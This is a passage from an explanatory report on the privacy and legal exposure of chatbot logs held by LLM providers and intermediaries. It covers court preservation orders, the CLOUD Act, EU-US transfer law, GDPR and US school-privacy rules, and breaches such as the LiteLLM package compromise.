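A lawsuit unrelated to schools or councils showed that a promise to delete data after 30 days can be unreliable. The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in a federal court in New York and wanted logs of its models' output as evidence. OpenAI was deleting some of those logs, partly because users asked it to.

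Ona T. Wang, the magistrate judge handling the evidence, at first refused to order OpenAI to keep everything. At a hearing in January 2025, she asked whether the company could separate or anonymise deleted chats. OpenAI objected that users had asked for deletion and that privacy laws around the world provide for it. By May, OpenAI had not told her whether it would preserve the deleted logs without an order, and the publishers had given her reason to think the volume of deleted logs was significant.

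In *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI on 13 May to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even when a user or a privacy law required its deletion. District Judge Stein upheld the order at a hearing on 26 June, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025).

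The two-page order lists no exempt products. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order applied to ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team and to API customers without zero data retention (ZDR). It did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers on ZDR endpoints, where OpenAI had nothing to preserve. The order therefore covered a university's own chatbot if it ran on an ordinary API account, but not the university's use of ChatGPT Edu.

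The duty to preserve logs lasted about four and a half months. The publishers and OpenAI agreed to end it as of 26 September, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York filed the agreement on 9 October as the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except for requests from the EEA, Switzerland or the UK. It also had to continue preserving logs for accounts linked to websites the publishers had listed, wherever those accounts were. Most of these look like news sites.

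In an October update, OpenAI described the remaining material as limited data from April to September 2025. Only a small legal and security team could open it, and OpenAI had not given it to the Times or the court.

If the exam-deferral conversation had taken place on 1 June 2025 at an American university with an ordinary API account, OpenAI would normally have deleted the logs by 1 July, and the university might have told students so. The court order would have required OpenAI to keep them, even though the university was not a party to the case. The outcome for a European university is less clear, because the exemption depends on where a request originated, and an API request comes from the institution's server, which may be in a different country from the student.

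Simon Willison, a software developer who follows these companies closely, wrote in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that paying API customers might switch to providers whose retention promises a court had not overridden. But a court could give any American provider a similar order. Among API customers, the order exempted only those with zero data retention (ZDR), whose text OpenAI had never stored.

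### The order to hand over 20 million chats

People often confuse the preservation order, which made OpenAI keep data, with a later production order in the same case. The production order, issued in autumn 2025, required OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers a random sample of 20 million consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) reports that the Times had first asked for 1.4 billion chats.

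| Product | OpenAI had to keep deleted logs | The 20 million chats came from it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT Team, later renamed Business | Yes | No |
| API without ZDR | Yes | No |
| API with ZDR | No | No |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No | No |

OpenAI planned to remove names, passwords and similar details from the chats before handing them over. It had offered instead to search the sample for chats that might contain Times articles, but the Times declined. According to Fox News' *OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy*, a Times spokesperson called OpenAI's warnings fear-mongering because OpenAI itself would anonymise the chats and a court order protected them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* reported in November 2025 that OpenAI was complying while it appealed.

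Removing names does not make a chat anonymous, however, because other details in it can still identify its author.

No institution's API traffic went to the publishers, but the sample may include conversations from school or council staff who used personal ChatGPT accounts in that period. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that cared about privacy would not hold so much data.

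### The CLOUD Act

US criminal investigators have a separate way to get data, a warrant under the Stored Communications Act. In a drugs case, prosecutors served Microsoft with such a warrant for data on a server in Ireland. An appeals court ruled in 2016 that the Act did not reach data abroad. The case was before the Supreme Court in March 2018 when Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, which extended these warrants to data that providers hold abroad.

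The central provision of the US CLOUD Act, now section 2713 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, requires a provider to preserve or disclose customers' data within its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. The provider must be subject to US jurisdiction, as the American law professors Swire and Daskal explain in their answers to foreign governments' questions.

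The statute covers companies that offer the public computer storage or processing services over a network, and a paid LLM API seems to fit that description. So a US warrant could still reach text that an institution stores in OpenAI's European region or in a Microsoft data centre in Sweden.

The U.S. Department of Justice stresses in *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) that investigators need a warrant from an independent judge to obtain the content of communications. They must show probable cause that a specific crime has occurred and describe what they want in detail. A prosecutor could seek one suspect's conversations with a council chatbot, but a request for every resident's conversations should fail.

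Swire and Daskal add that a US judge cannot authorise a wiretap in Europe, so the place of processing does matter somewhat. A US warrant can reach text that an American provider has stored in Europe, but a US court cannot order the interception of text as it passes through a European machine. Regional processing is therefore worth more than regional storage to an institution with ZDR, whose text exists only while the model is running.

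Providers can also fight a demand, as Microsoft did. A company may argue that the order is unlawful, too burdensome or in conflict with another country's law. According to EconoTimes' *Reuters* (2026), courts facing such a conflict weigh the interests of both governments, the importance of the evidence and whether there is a less damaging way to get it. But the right to object belongs to the provider, so an institution depends on the provider to use it.

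American officials argue that critics single out the United States unfairly, because other countries also claim the power to demand data stored abroad. The Justice Department lists Australia, France, Ireland, Spain and the UK among them. More than 60 countries had joined the Budapest Convention on cybercrime by 2019, and it requires each of them to have such a power over companies in its territory. This is a fair point about the law, but it matters less to a French council, which is already subject to French courts and would prefer not to be subject to American ones too.

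On 23 November 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio instructed US diplomats to push back against foreign objections to the CLOUD Act, as The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns* (2026) and EconoTimes reported from a Reuters story. In his memo, Rubio complained about SecNumCloud, a French certificate for cloud services that requires protection against legal demands from outside the EU, and about the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which would give public authorities purchasing rules that favour independence from non-European providers. EU governments aim to adopt that law in late 2027, so councils cannot rely on it yet.

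### Sending personal data from the EU to the United States

The CLOUD Act concerns what American authorities can demand, while EU data protection law decides whether a European institution may send personal data to the United States at all. The GDPR allows transfers to countries outside the EU only on certain grounds. The simplest is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data well enough.

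The Commission has made three such arrangements with the United States. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) reports that the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, struck down the first two, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020, because of American surveillance and the lack of a proper remedy for Europeans. The third, the Data Privacy Framework, dates from July 2023. American companies join it by making public commitments, and an institution that relies on it should check that its provider has joined. More than 3,700 organisations were taking part as of November 2026.

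Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. He argued that the Data Protection Review Court, the US court that hears Europeans' complaints, is not independent and that US agencies can collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. The General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. On 31 October he appealed, asking the Court of Justice to set that judgment aside and either annul the framework or send the case back to the General Court (EUR-Lex). Nash (2025), in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, judged that the framework had survived but remained politically fragile.

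A second threat to the framework came on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces companies' promises under the framework, and EU law requires independent oversight. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, noyb, the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems's privacy group, counts 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision. The group also points out that the review court is part of the US Justice Department. The court's independence depends on an executive order that a president can change at any time.

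EU and US officials disagree with noyb. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) quotes Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission, who told a conference in November that the ruling mainly concerns the commercial side of the framework, not US government access. Her point answers the objection about the FTC better than the one about the review court, which is entirely about government access. The EU's data protection board had already asked the Commission in July for a review.

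As of 19 November 2026, the Court of Justice had not ruled on Latombe's appeal, and Schrems had not filed the new complaint that his lawyers were drafting. The framework therefore remains valid, and European universities may still rely on it. Klingvall stressed that the GDPR's other transfer tools do not depend on the ruling. The most common is a set of standard contract clauses approved by the Commission. Institutions that include these clauses in their contracts now could fall back on them if the court struck down the framework. But the 2020 judgment requires anyone who uses the clauses to check whether the other country's law lets the recipient comply with them, and a judgment against the framework would make that check harder to pass.

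### Keys, subsidiaries and European hosts

Cloud companies have several answers to customers who worry about American demands.

The first is encryption. If the customer alone holds the key to a stored file, the provider can hand over only scrambled data. Microsoft lets Foundry customers manage their own keys for most stored data, and in October 2026 it gave them more control over keys, according to *Microsoft expands sovereign cloud offerings as data control concerns grow* (Singal, 2026). If the customer keeps the key in the provider's own key service, the provider may still be able to use it. The keys also protect only stored text, because the model has to work with unencrypted text while it answers a question.

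Some American companies sign contracts through a European subsidiary. This affects which law governs the contract but may not stop a US warrant. Swire (2020), in *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control*, explains that the CLOUD Act made the provider's control of the data the deciding factor, rather than the data's location. If staff at an American headquarters can open files that a subsidiary keeps in Frankfurt, a court has good grounds to find that the parent controls them. A subsidiary has a much stronger case against a warrant if it runs its own systems and the parent cannot access them.

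Microsoft's October launch was partly meant to narrow that access. Stanciuc (2026), in *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud*, describes how European partners will oversee its engineers' access to customers' systems. Oversight makes secret access harder, but Microsoft is still an American company subject to US law. The same launch lets customers run Microsoft's AI software on their own hardware without an internet connection, so Microsoft holds no copy of their data.

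A European provider with no business in the United States is harder for US courts to reach, since Swire and Daskal found no mechanism for a US court to issue a warrant to a company outside the country. But BSA, a software industry group, says the CLOUD Act applies to any provider under US jurisdiction, wherever it is based, so a European company with an American office may be covered.

A final counterargument is that such demands are rare. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's head of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US government without France's consent. He replied that he could not, but that it had never happened. BSA adds that customers know their data better than the cloud company does and are better placed to answer a demand.

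Carniaux's answer is somewhat reassuring, but it comes from a company that sells cloud services, and American courts can forbid a provider from telling a customer about a demand for data. For a chatbot that answers questions about rubbish collection, the risk is probably too small to determine the choice of provider. It matters more for an immigration advice service, whose users may have reason to fear a particular government.

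### Chatbot logs as public records

Residents may also be able to obtain the logs without a court order. Many countries give the public a right to see information that public bodies hold, through laws such as the UK's Freedom of Information Act and US state public-records laws. These laws generally cover records in any form, so they apply to a council's chatbot logs much as they do to its emails. The UK act also covers information that another organisation holds on a public body's behalf, which could include a chatbot vendor's copy of the logs.

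Journalists have already used these laws to get officials' conversations with AI. In March 2025 the magazine New Scientist published questions that Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT. It had obtained them through a freedom of information request to his department. Kyle had asked which podcasts he should appear on and why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. Later that year, reporters in Washington State obtained thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from officials in the cities of Everett and Bellingham.

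In both cases the users were officials at work. Residents who use a council's chatbot have a stronger claim to privacy, and disclosure laws usually let a public body withhold personal data. Staff still have to find and black out that data, including details that identify a person without a name, so preparing a month of conversations for release could take days. The chatbot's instructions are much easier to release, and journalists may well ask for them, since the instructions contain the rules on what the chatbot declines to discuss.

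An institution can reduce the work of answering records requests by keeping logs for less time, but it has to set the period in advance. In the UK, destroying a record to block an existing request is a criminal offence. Zero data retention (ZDR) at the provider makes no difference here, because the copy the public can request is usually the one on the institution's own server.

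## What privacy law requires of public bodies and schools

If a student's diagnosis leaks, she will probably complain to her university, even if the leak happened at the model provider. Under European law, the university is usually the right place to complain, because the GDPR places most duties on the controller, the party that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor is a company that handles the data for the controller and on its instructions. The UK kept a very similar law when it left the EU.

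A university is the data controller if it launches a chatbot, chooses the model and decides which records the chatbot can search. The model provider is normally its processor. If the university buys the chatbot from a vendor, the vendor is the processor and the model provider is the vendor's subcontractor. The university can claim money back from a supplier that breaks its contract but must still answer to the student and the regulator.

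### When the provider acts for itself

A provider that uses the text for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use. Training models is the clearest example, and Barberá (2025), in *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations*, adds keeping data for the provider's own monitoring. She thinks most companies that sell access to hosted models are controllers for some of what they do, and that provider and customer may often be joint controllers, who share responsibility.

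This seems too broad for business API accounts, where the standard terms rule out training, but it fits the abuse logs. The provider keeps those largely to protect its own service and decides who may read them. A university that tells students the provider acts only on the university's instructions may be wrong about the logs, so its privacy notice should mention them separately.

### The controller's duties

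The institution needs a legal basis, which is one of six grounds on which the GDPR allows the use of personal data. Public bodies mostly rely on the ground that covers public-interest tasks given to them by law. Dealing with exam deferrals is plausibly part of a university's task. The use of personal data must also be necessary for the task, which is harder to show if the chatbot could answer from the published rules without knowing who is ill. A student who mentions glandular fever has supplied health data, even if the chatbot didn't ask for it. Using health data needs a further justification, such as a law that allows its use for reasons of substantial public interest.

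The institution also needs a written contract with each processor. The processor must follow documented instructions, keep the data secure, bind its staff to confidentiality, help with people's requests about their data, delete or return the data when the service ends, and allow audits. Large providers publish a standard contract that customers accept when they sign up. A small council can rarely negotiate changes to it, so its main choice is which provider to use.

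Processors may use subcontractors only with the controller's permission. Most contracts give general permission, and the processor must then tell the controller about changes to its subcontractors so that the controller can object. The list of subcontractors can be longer than a buyer expects. For example, it should include Cloudflare if the chatbot uses OpenAI's US or EU API address. Transfers of personal data outside the EU, including those to subcontractors, need their own legal ground.

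Under the principle of data minimisation, the institution may use only the personal data it needs. For a chatbot, this mostly limits what each request to the LLM API may contain. A chatbot does not need a student's name or number to explain exam rules, and it sends too much if it includes the student's whole file to answer a question about one deadline.

People can ask for a copy of their data and, in many cases, for its deletion. The institution normally has a month to respond. For a request about the exam conversation, it would have to search its own database and check with the provider and any vendor. The right to deletion has an exception for data that a public task requires, so the university could refuse to delete the record of a deferral it had granted. Refusing to delete old chat logs that nobody uses would be much harder to justify.

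Before a controller starts any use of data that is likely to put people at high risk, it must write a data protection impact assessment. In it, the controller describes the planned use, assesses whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and how it will address them. Barberá's list of common triggers includes new technologies, health data and children's data, so a school or benefits chatbot will almost always need an assessment. If a high risk remains that the institution cannot reduce, it must consult the data protection authority before launch.

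A service that passes a security review can still raise privacy questions. The University of Oxford's *Use Generative AI services safely* allows staff to use the university's licensed ChatGPT Edu and Google Gemini for confidential information, but says they should still discuss any use of personal data with the university's compliance team. Oxford requires a security assessment before staff use other AI services, and warns that a full assessment is generally impossible for free ones.

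### Why consent rarely works

Public bodies may be unable to rely on a consent box, even though it looks like the simplest legal basis, because consent counts under the GDPR only if people give it freely. According to the law's preamble, this is unlikely when there is a clear imbalance of power, especially if the controller is a public authority. A resident who needs housing benefit has little choice but to tick the box if the chatbot has replaced the phone line.

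Pupils have even less choice. In 2019 the Swedish data protection authority fined the municipality of Skellefteå for testing face recognition to take attendance in a school. The school had obtained consent, but the authority ruled it invalid because pupils depend on the school.

People can also withdraw consent at any time, and the institution then has to stop using the data and usually delete it. Deletion is harder when the provider's logs also contain copies.

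Consent is a more plausible legal basis if people lose nothing by refusing, for instance if a staffed phone line gives the same help just as fast. Barberá nevertheless recommends explicit parental consent for a school system that monitors pupils' progress. Explicit consent is one way to justify using health data, but it has the same weakness here, because if the whole class uses the system, a child whose parent refuses gets less support than the others. The school would do better to look for a basis in education law.

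### How one method scores a chatbot's risks

The GDPR does not prescribe how to measure risk, but Barberá's report offers a method. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, commissioned the report and published it in April 2025, but the report presents her views, not the board's official position.

Her first worked example is a customer-service chatbot for a company that sells kitchen equipment. When customers sign in, the chatbot retrieves their details from the company's customer database and sends them to a cloud-hosted model. She identifies eight risks, including a data breach, unlimited storage, unlawful transfer and a failure to respect people's rights.

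For each risk she scores seven likelihood criteria from 1 to 4 and takes the average. The data breach gets 3, 1, 3, 1, 2, 3 and 2, which averages 2.14 and falls in the "low" band. Severity has eleven criteria, but here the highest score on any of seven of them decides the level. The breach reaches 3, or "significant". The two levels then meet in a matrix:

| Severity | Unlikely | Low likelihood | High likelihood | Very high likelihood |
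|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very limited | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Limited | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Significant | Medium | High | Very high | Very high |
| Very significant | Very high | Very high | Very high | Very high |

All eight risks are rated low in likelihood and significant in severity, which makes them high risks. The company then adds safeguards, such as encryption, access controls, deletion deadlines and filters on what the chatbot retrieves. These reduce the severity to "limited" and the risks to medium, a level Barberá calls not yet acceptable. The company can reduce the likelihood further, insure itself, or reconsider how much risk it tolerates and record its reasons for accepting the remaining risk.

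The scores are invented for the example, so they are not evidence of how risky real chatbots are. The example is more useful for showing how much the result depends on the rule for combining scores. If Barberá had averaged severity as she averaged likelihood, every risk would have been rated medium before any safeguards were applied. An institution that reads a supplier's risk assessment should check which rule the supplier used.

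A council's benefits chatbot would probably be rated a higher risk than a kitchen shop's. Barberá counts sensitive data and vulnerable people, including those who use social services, as signs of high risk, and neither applied to the shop. In her matrix, a score of 4 on any of the seven deciding severity criteria makes the risk very high, however unlikely the event. Stronger passwords would only make a leak less likely, so they would not lower such a rating. The council would have to reduce the harm a leak could do, mainly by sending less sensitive text to the LLM provider.

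In the second case, a school buys an LLM-based system that analyses test scores, completed assignments, attendance and teachers' feedback, then recommends exercises or alerts parents. Barberá lists eleven risks for this case, some of them specific to schools, but does not score them. The system might infer that a pupil has dyslexia or ADHD, which would be health data nobody had decided to collect. Constant monitoring could stigmatise pupils, and a wrong recommendation could hold a pupil back if no teacher checked it.

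Her remedies include having a teacher review important recommendations, setting a fixed date for deleting data, and getting proof from the vendor that its training data was lawful. Without scores, it is unclear from the case whether these would be enough. A school would have to work that out in its own assessment, with teachers and parents.

The EU's AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, public bodies that use these systems will also have to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights. A chatbot that only explains term dates should fall outside this class.

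### American rules for schools

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. Schools have to follow federal laws on education records and children's data, as well as their state's laws.

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974 generally requires schools and universities that receive federal education money to get written consent before they disclose identifiable information from a student's education records. Parents give this consent until the student turns 18 or enters college. Without exceptions, a school would need written consent from every family before putting pupil records on an outside company's server.

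Most schools rely on the "school official" exception, which lets them treat a contractor like a member of staff. The contractor must:

- do a job that the school would otherwise give to its own employees,
- be under the school's direct control in how it uses and keeps the records,
- use the records only for that job and not pass them on without permission, and
- fit the definition of a school official with a legitimate educational interest in the school's annual notice to parents.

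A model provider can meet these conditions if its contract bans training on the school's data and lets the school decide on deletion. Direct control is the difficult condition, because a provider that decides how long it keeps logs is not fully under the school's control. No federal rule defines how much independence a provider may have.

A teacher's own account also causes trouble under the exception, because the company's promises to the teacher do not put it under the school's control. When Anthropic launched Claude for Teachers in summer 2026, it promised to align its data protections with FERPA. In August, it clarified that teachers who upload student work without their district's approval might still break the law (Sparks, 2026, *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*).

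FERPA's enforcement is weak. Families cannot sue under it, and the main penalty, the loss of federal funding, is so drastic that the government avoids imposing it.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) applies to commercial online services, so it usually covers the chatbot vendor and not the public school. A service must get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. The FTC, which enforces the law, published its amendments as *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) on 22 April 2025, and most companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply. Finnegan, a law firm, puts the maximum penalty at $53,088 per violation.

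The amended COPPA rule requires separate parental consent before a service discloses a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. According to Akin's *New COPPA Obligations for AI Technologies Collecting Data from Children* (2025), the FTC's commentary does not treat disclosure for training AI as integral. A vendor probably doesn't need the separate consent to forward a ten-year-old's question to a model for an answer, but it does if the model provider also trains on the question.

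Services are no longer allowed to keep children's data indefinitely, so API features that store data with no automatic expiry, such as OpenAI's stored conversations, are risky for a primary school chatbot.

FTC guidance has long allowed schools to give COPPA consent on parents' behalf, as long as the company uses the data only for the school's educational purposes. The FTC proposed writing this into the COPPA rule, along with limits on what education companies could do with pupils' data. It dropped both ideas because they might conflict with expected changes to FERPA (Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz). For now, the agency will keep enforcing its existing guidance (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), which it can change more easily than a rule.

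States fill some of these gaps. Under New York's Education Law 2-d, companies that receive student data from a school district under a contract may not sell it or use it for marketing. They must encrypt it and report a breach to the district within seven days. Subcontractors take on the same duties. The state's regulations treat using the data to develop or improve products for students as a commercial purpose, so training a tutoring model on pupils' questions would be hard to justify under them.

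The New York law is useful for a school that builds its own chatbot because its duties depend on the data, not the type of product. But it protects data from student records, so it is less clear how far it covers what a pupil types into a chatbot unprompted. It does not cover universities.

### England's standards for AI products in schools

In England, the Department for Education has set out what it expects of generative AI products for schools and colleges. It published the first version in January 2025 and a longer one, now called product safety standards, in January 2026. These are not laws, but schools can use them as a checklist when questioning suppliers.

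On privacy, the department expects suppliers to carry out an impact assessment during development and keep it up to date. It also expects them to explain their use of data in language that suits the pupils' age. Suppliers should not use personal data for commercial purposes, including training, unless they have confirmed a lawful basis. Products should also resist jailbreaking, in which a user tricks the model into ignoring its rules. The 2026 version added expectations about emotional dependence, manipulation and pupils' mental health.

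The department also expects products to alert school staff when a pupil looks for harmful content or discloses something that suggests a risk to their safety. To do that, software has to read every message and keep enough of it for a teacher to act on, which is in tension with data minimisation. A school can satisfy both by keeping the alerts on its own system for a short, fixed time and using zero data retention at the provider. It should also tell pupils that somebody may read what they write, since a child who believes the chat is private may say more.

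### Age limits in providers' terms

A school can comply with all these laws and still break its contract with the provider. Google's terms for the Gemini API bar customers from using it in services aimed at, or likely to be used by, people under 18. A secondary school that builds a homework helper on the API therefore breaches the terms, even if every parent agrees. Google does offer Gemini to pupils through its education accounts, under different terms.

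The phrase about likely use also applies outside schools. A university's admissions chatbot mostly serves 17-year-olds, and younger teenagers will use a council chatbot that answers questions about bus passes.

Other providers have different rules on minors. OpenAI's business terms have barred customers from sending it personal data of children under 13. Anthropic requires users of its own chat app to be adults but has let organisations build products for minors on its API if they add safeguards such as age checks and content filters. These terms change often, so the institution should read the current version before it chooses a model. If its vendor can switch models, it should also ask the vendor about the terms for the other models.

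### Microsoft's agreement with the teachers' union

Because American law leaves so much to contracts, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union with nearly 1.9 million members, has tried to improve them. On 7 September 2026 Microsoft signed the *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) of the National Academy for AI Instruction, which trains teachers to use AI. The union set up the academy in 2025 with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, so Microsoft helped fund the body whose standard it signed.

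Microsoft promises not to train AI on student or educator data, with a narrow exception for safety and security tools such as those that detect self-harm or grooming. It may not sell the data or use it for advertising. It must report a suspected breach within 72 hours, publish a list of its subcontractors and delete data within 180 days of a school's request. When Microsoft acts only as a data processor, the school must obtain any consent needed for pupils under 13.

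Districts that write these terms into their contracts can end the contract or seek damages if Microsoft breaks them. The agreement's text requires a district to ask for the terms, although Microsoft's president told reporters that the company would extend the agreement to every school district in the country. K-12 Dive reported that districts could add the terms to current contracts from 1 November without renewing. Parents cannot enforce the contract and depend on the district to do it.

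The agreement covers AI products designed and marketed mainly for education, but not general-purpose cloud and development products. It therefore probably does not cover a chatbot that a district builds on a model in Microsoft Foundry, even though the same children would use it.

Sparks raises a problem with what the agreement calls telemetry, technical data about how people use the tools. Microsoft may use it to improve products once it has removed identifying details, but not to train generative models or profile students. In Sparks's hypothetical example, a teacher uploads notes on a reading group for pupils with dyslexia, a pupil's essay describes a family quarrel on holiday in Maine, and a second teacher wants help with a letter to a child whose parents split up after that holiday. An AI system with all three could work out who the child is. Studies have shown that models can re-identify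 people from supposedly anonymous data, but none has used student data. The agreement also treats essays and uploads as protected data, not telemetry, so the example is better evidence against trusting anonymised text in general than against this clause.

Microsoft can leave the agreement on 60 days' notice, but the bans on training and sale would still apply. It also lacks one of the required certificates, for managing AI systems, and aims to get it by the end of 2027.

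Josh Golin, who runs the child-safety group Fairplay, called the safeguards meaningful but told the Associated Press that they don't address whether AI belongs in classrooms. According to ABC News' *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students* (2026), he worries that schools will take good privacy terms as a reason to use the product. Google, the dominant supplier of technology to American schools, had not said whether it would offer similar terms. New York City and Los Angeles had already paused student use of AI for a year.

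The Massachusetts Teachers Association shares Golin's concern. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech Campaign Toolkit* (2026) offers school committees model resolutions for a moratorium on AI tools that students use. The union wants AI kept out of public education until people fully understand its risks. It also objects to private companies collecting student data at all, so a better contract would not resolve its objection.

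### The Massachusetts state assistant

In February 2026 Massachusetts announced that it would give about 40,000 state employees an assistant based on ChatGPT, under a three-year contract with OpenAI worth roughly $4.3 million a year. The governor called it a first for a whole executive branch. Pioneer Institute's *Massachusetts State Government and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) disputes this and lists Vermont, New Jersey, Maryland and Utah as earlier users of similar tools.

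Staff who handle residents' cases use this assistant, but residents do not. CommonWealth Beacon, a Massachusetts news site, points out that the tool is useful to a caseworker or benefits processor only if it can work with the data they handle, such as medical histories and tax records.

Jason Snyder, the state's technology secretary, told the site that the contract bans training on the state's data and requires OpenAI to keep that data in Massachusetts. OpenAI's published regions for API customers include the United States but no individual state, so the location promise would have to come from the state's own contract. Snyder also said that managers cannot see what their staff type, that the state regularly checks the protections, and that it was building a separate workspace for health data. He said it would be "a public embarrassment" for OpenAI if data did leave, but that is a weaker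 safeguard than damages or an independent audit.

Employees don't have to use the assistant, but residents have little choice over whether their caseworker does. The same problem makes consent a poor legal basis in Europe. State agencies have duties under the Massachusetts Fair Information Practices Act, an older law on the personal data that agencies and their contractors hold, but it requires nothing like the GDPR's impact assessment.

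The Shoestring (2026), a local news outlet, found from state records that the state is also piloting AI that transcribes phone calls about food benefits and writes summaries that caseworkers save to the caller's file. Callers may mention their health or immigration status.

Much of the opposition comes from labour. Unions back a bill, the FAIR Act, that mainly limits how employers use AI to monitor and evaluate workers. One clause would also bar state agencies from buying or using automated decision systems unless a law specifically authorised it, similar to the European requirement for a legal basis. Whether this covers a writing assistant would depend on the final wording. A separate privacy bill had passed the state House by June 2026, but it is aimed at companies' data collection and would not determine what the state itself may send to OpenAI.

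After a series of AI hacking incidents, a reporter went back to state officials in October to ask how they protect residents' data. *State says resident data is safe with state AI tool* (Smith, 2026) reports that the officials defended the state's AI tool and that advocates still had concerns. Lawmakers were still considering privacy and AI bills.

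## Leaks at the companies between the chatbot and the model

Privacy laws and contracts govern how a chatbot's suppliers handle data, but a supplier that intends to comply can still leak it. Several leaks disclosed since late 2025 happened at companies most chatbot users have never heard of, such as an analytics service or the host of a single open-weight model.

### What each intermediary adds

Encryption on an internet connection protects text only between one machine and the next. A gateway or reseller has to decrypt each request to see which model it is for, and encrypts it again before passing it on. In the exam-deferral example, each of these companies handles the whole conversation and may log it.

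Intermediaries also hold provider keys. A thief who copies one from a gateway can run up the institution's bill and, if the key's permissions allow it, access files and search indexes that the provider stores for the account. A chatbot vendor may also hold a login to the student records system, which is worth more to a thief than any single conversation.

| Intermediary | Text that passes through it | Keys it may hold |
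|---|---|---|
| Chatbot vendor | Every question and answer, plus any records the institution connects | The provider key and logins to the institution's records |
| Gateway | Every request and answer | Keys to every provider the institution uses |
| Reseller | Every request and answer | Its own provider keys |
| Outside service that the model calls | Whatever part of the conversation the model passes on | Sometimes a login to the user's account there |
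| Analytics service | Usually account details and page visits | Usually none |

Attackers can also extract data by typing into the chatbot itself, but the incidents below needed no access to the chatbot.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is free software that lets a program reach many providers' models through one interface, and many organisations run it as their gateway. *Proof Over Prediction*, by the security company Zenity, puts its downloads at close to 100 million a month.

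On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. They had obtained LiteLLM's publishing credentials by tampering with Trivy, a security scanner that ran in LiteLLM's build system.

The malicious code searched the machine for passwords and keys, including cloud logins, database passwords and the provider keys that developers usually keep in settings files. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. In version 1.82.7, the code ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component, and in version 1.82.8 it ran whenever Python started on the machine, even if nothing was using LiteLLM.

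An engineer at the company FutureSearch noticed the attack because a bug made the malware launch copies of itself until his computer ran out of memory. LiteLLM was on his computer only because another tool had downloaded it as one of its components.

LiteLLM's maintainers said the versions were available for about 40 minutes, but other accounts say up to about three hours. FutureSearch counted roughly 47,000 downloads in 46 minutes, while PyPI's own count was more than 119,000. The research group vx-underground estimated that about half a million machines were infected. Automated systems download the same package many times a day, so there were probably fewer affected organisations than downloads, but one infected machine can hold credentials for many others.

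The attackers wrote the code to collect credentials, so it did not copy conversations passing through a gateway. The database passwords it took could still have given them access to a gateway's stored logs. Organisations that ran LiteLLM's official ready-made package were not affected, because it fixed the exact version of each component instead of fetching the newest.

### The Mixpanel breach

A university that runs no gateway still depends on its provider's suppliers. OpenAI used Mixpanel, a web analytics company, to study how people used the website where API customers manage their accounts. On 9 November 2025, Mixpanel found that an attacker had exported some of its data. Mixpanel gave OpenAI a copy of the affected data on 25 November, and OpenAI told its customers the next day.

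The data included the names and email addresses on API accounts, along with users' approximate locations, browsers, operating systems, and user or organisation IDs. It did not include prompts, answers, passwords, API keys or payment details. OpenAI's own systems were not breached, and the company stopped using Mixpanel.

At a university, the leak affected the few developers and IT staff with a login to OpenAI's account website. The data did not include students who used the chatbot. The main danger was follow-up phishing, which OpenAI warned about at the time. An email that addresses a developer by name, quotes the correct organisation number and asks them to renew an expired key is much more convincing than ordinary spam, and a developer who falls for it may give away the key.

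Neither zero data retention (ZDR) nor data residency would have helped, since neither covers account details.

### The 302.ai leak

Resellers hold conversations as well as account details. In October 2026, a leak at 302.ai, which sells pay-as-you-go access to many companies' models, exposed 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs.

The logs made up less than 1% of the files but were probably the most sensitive part. One log can contain a whole conversation. The number of people affected could be far below 144,000, or well above it if users pasted in documents about others.

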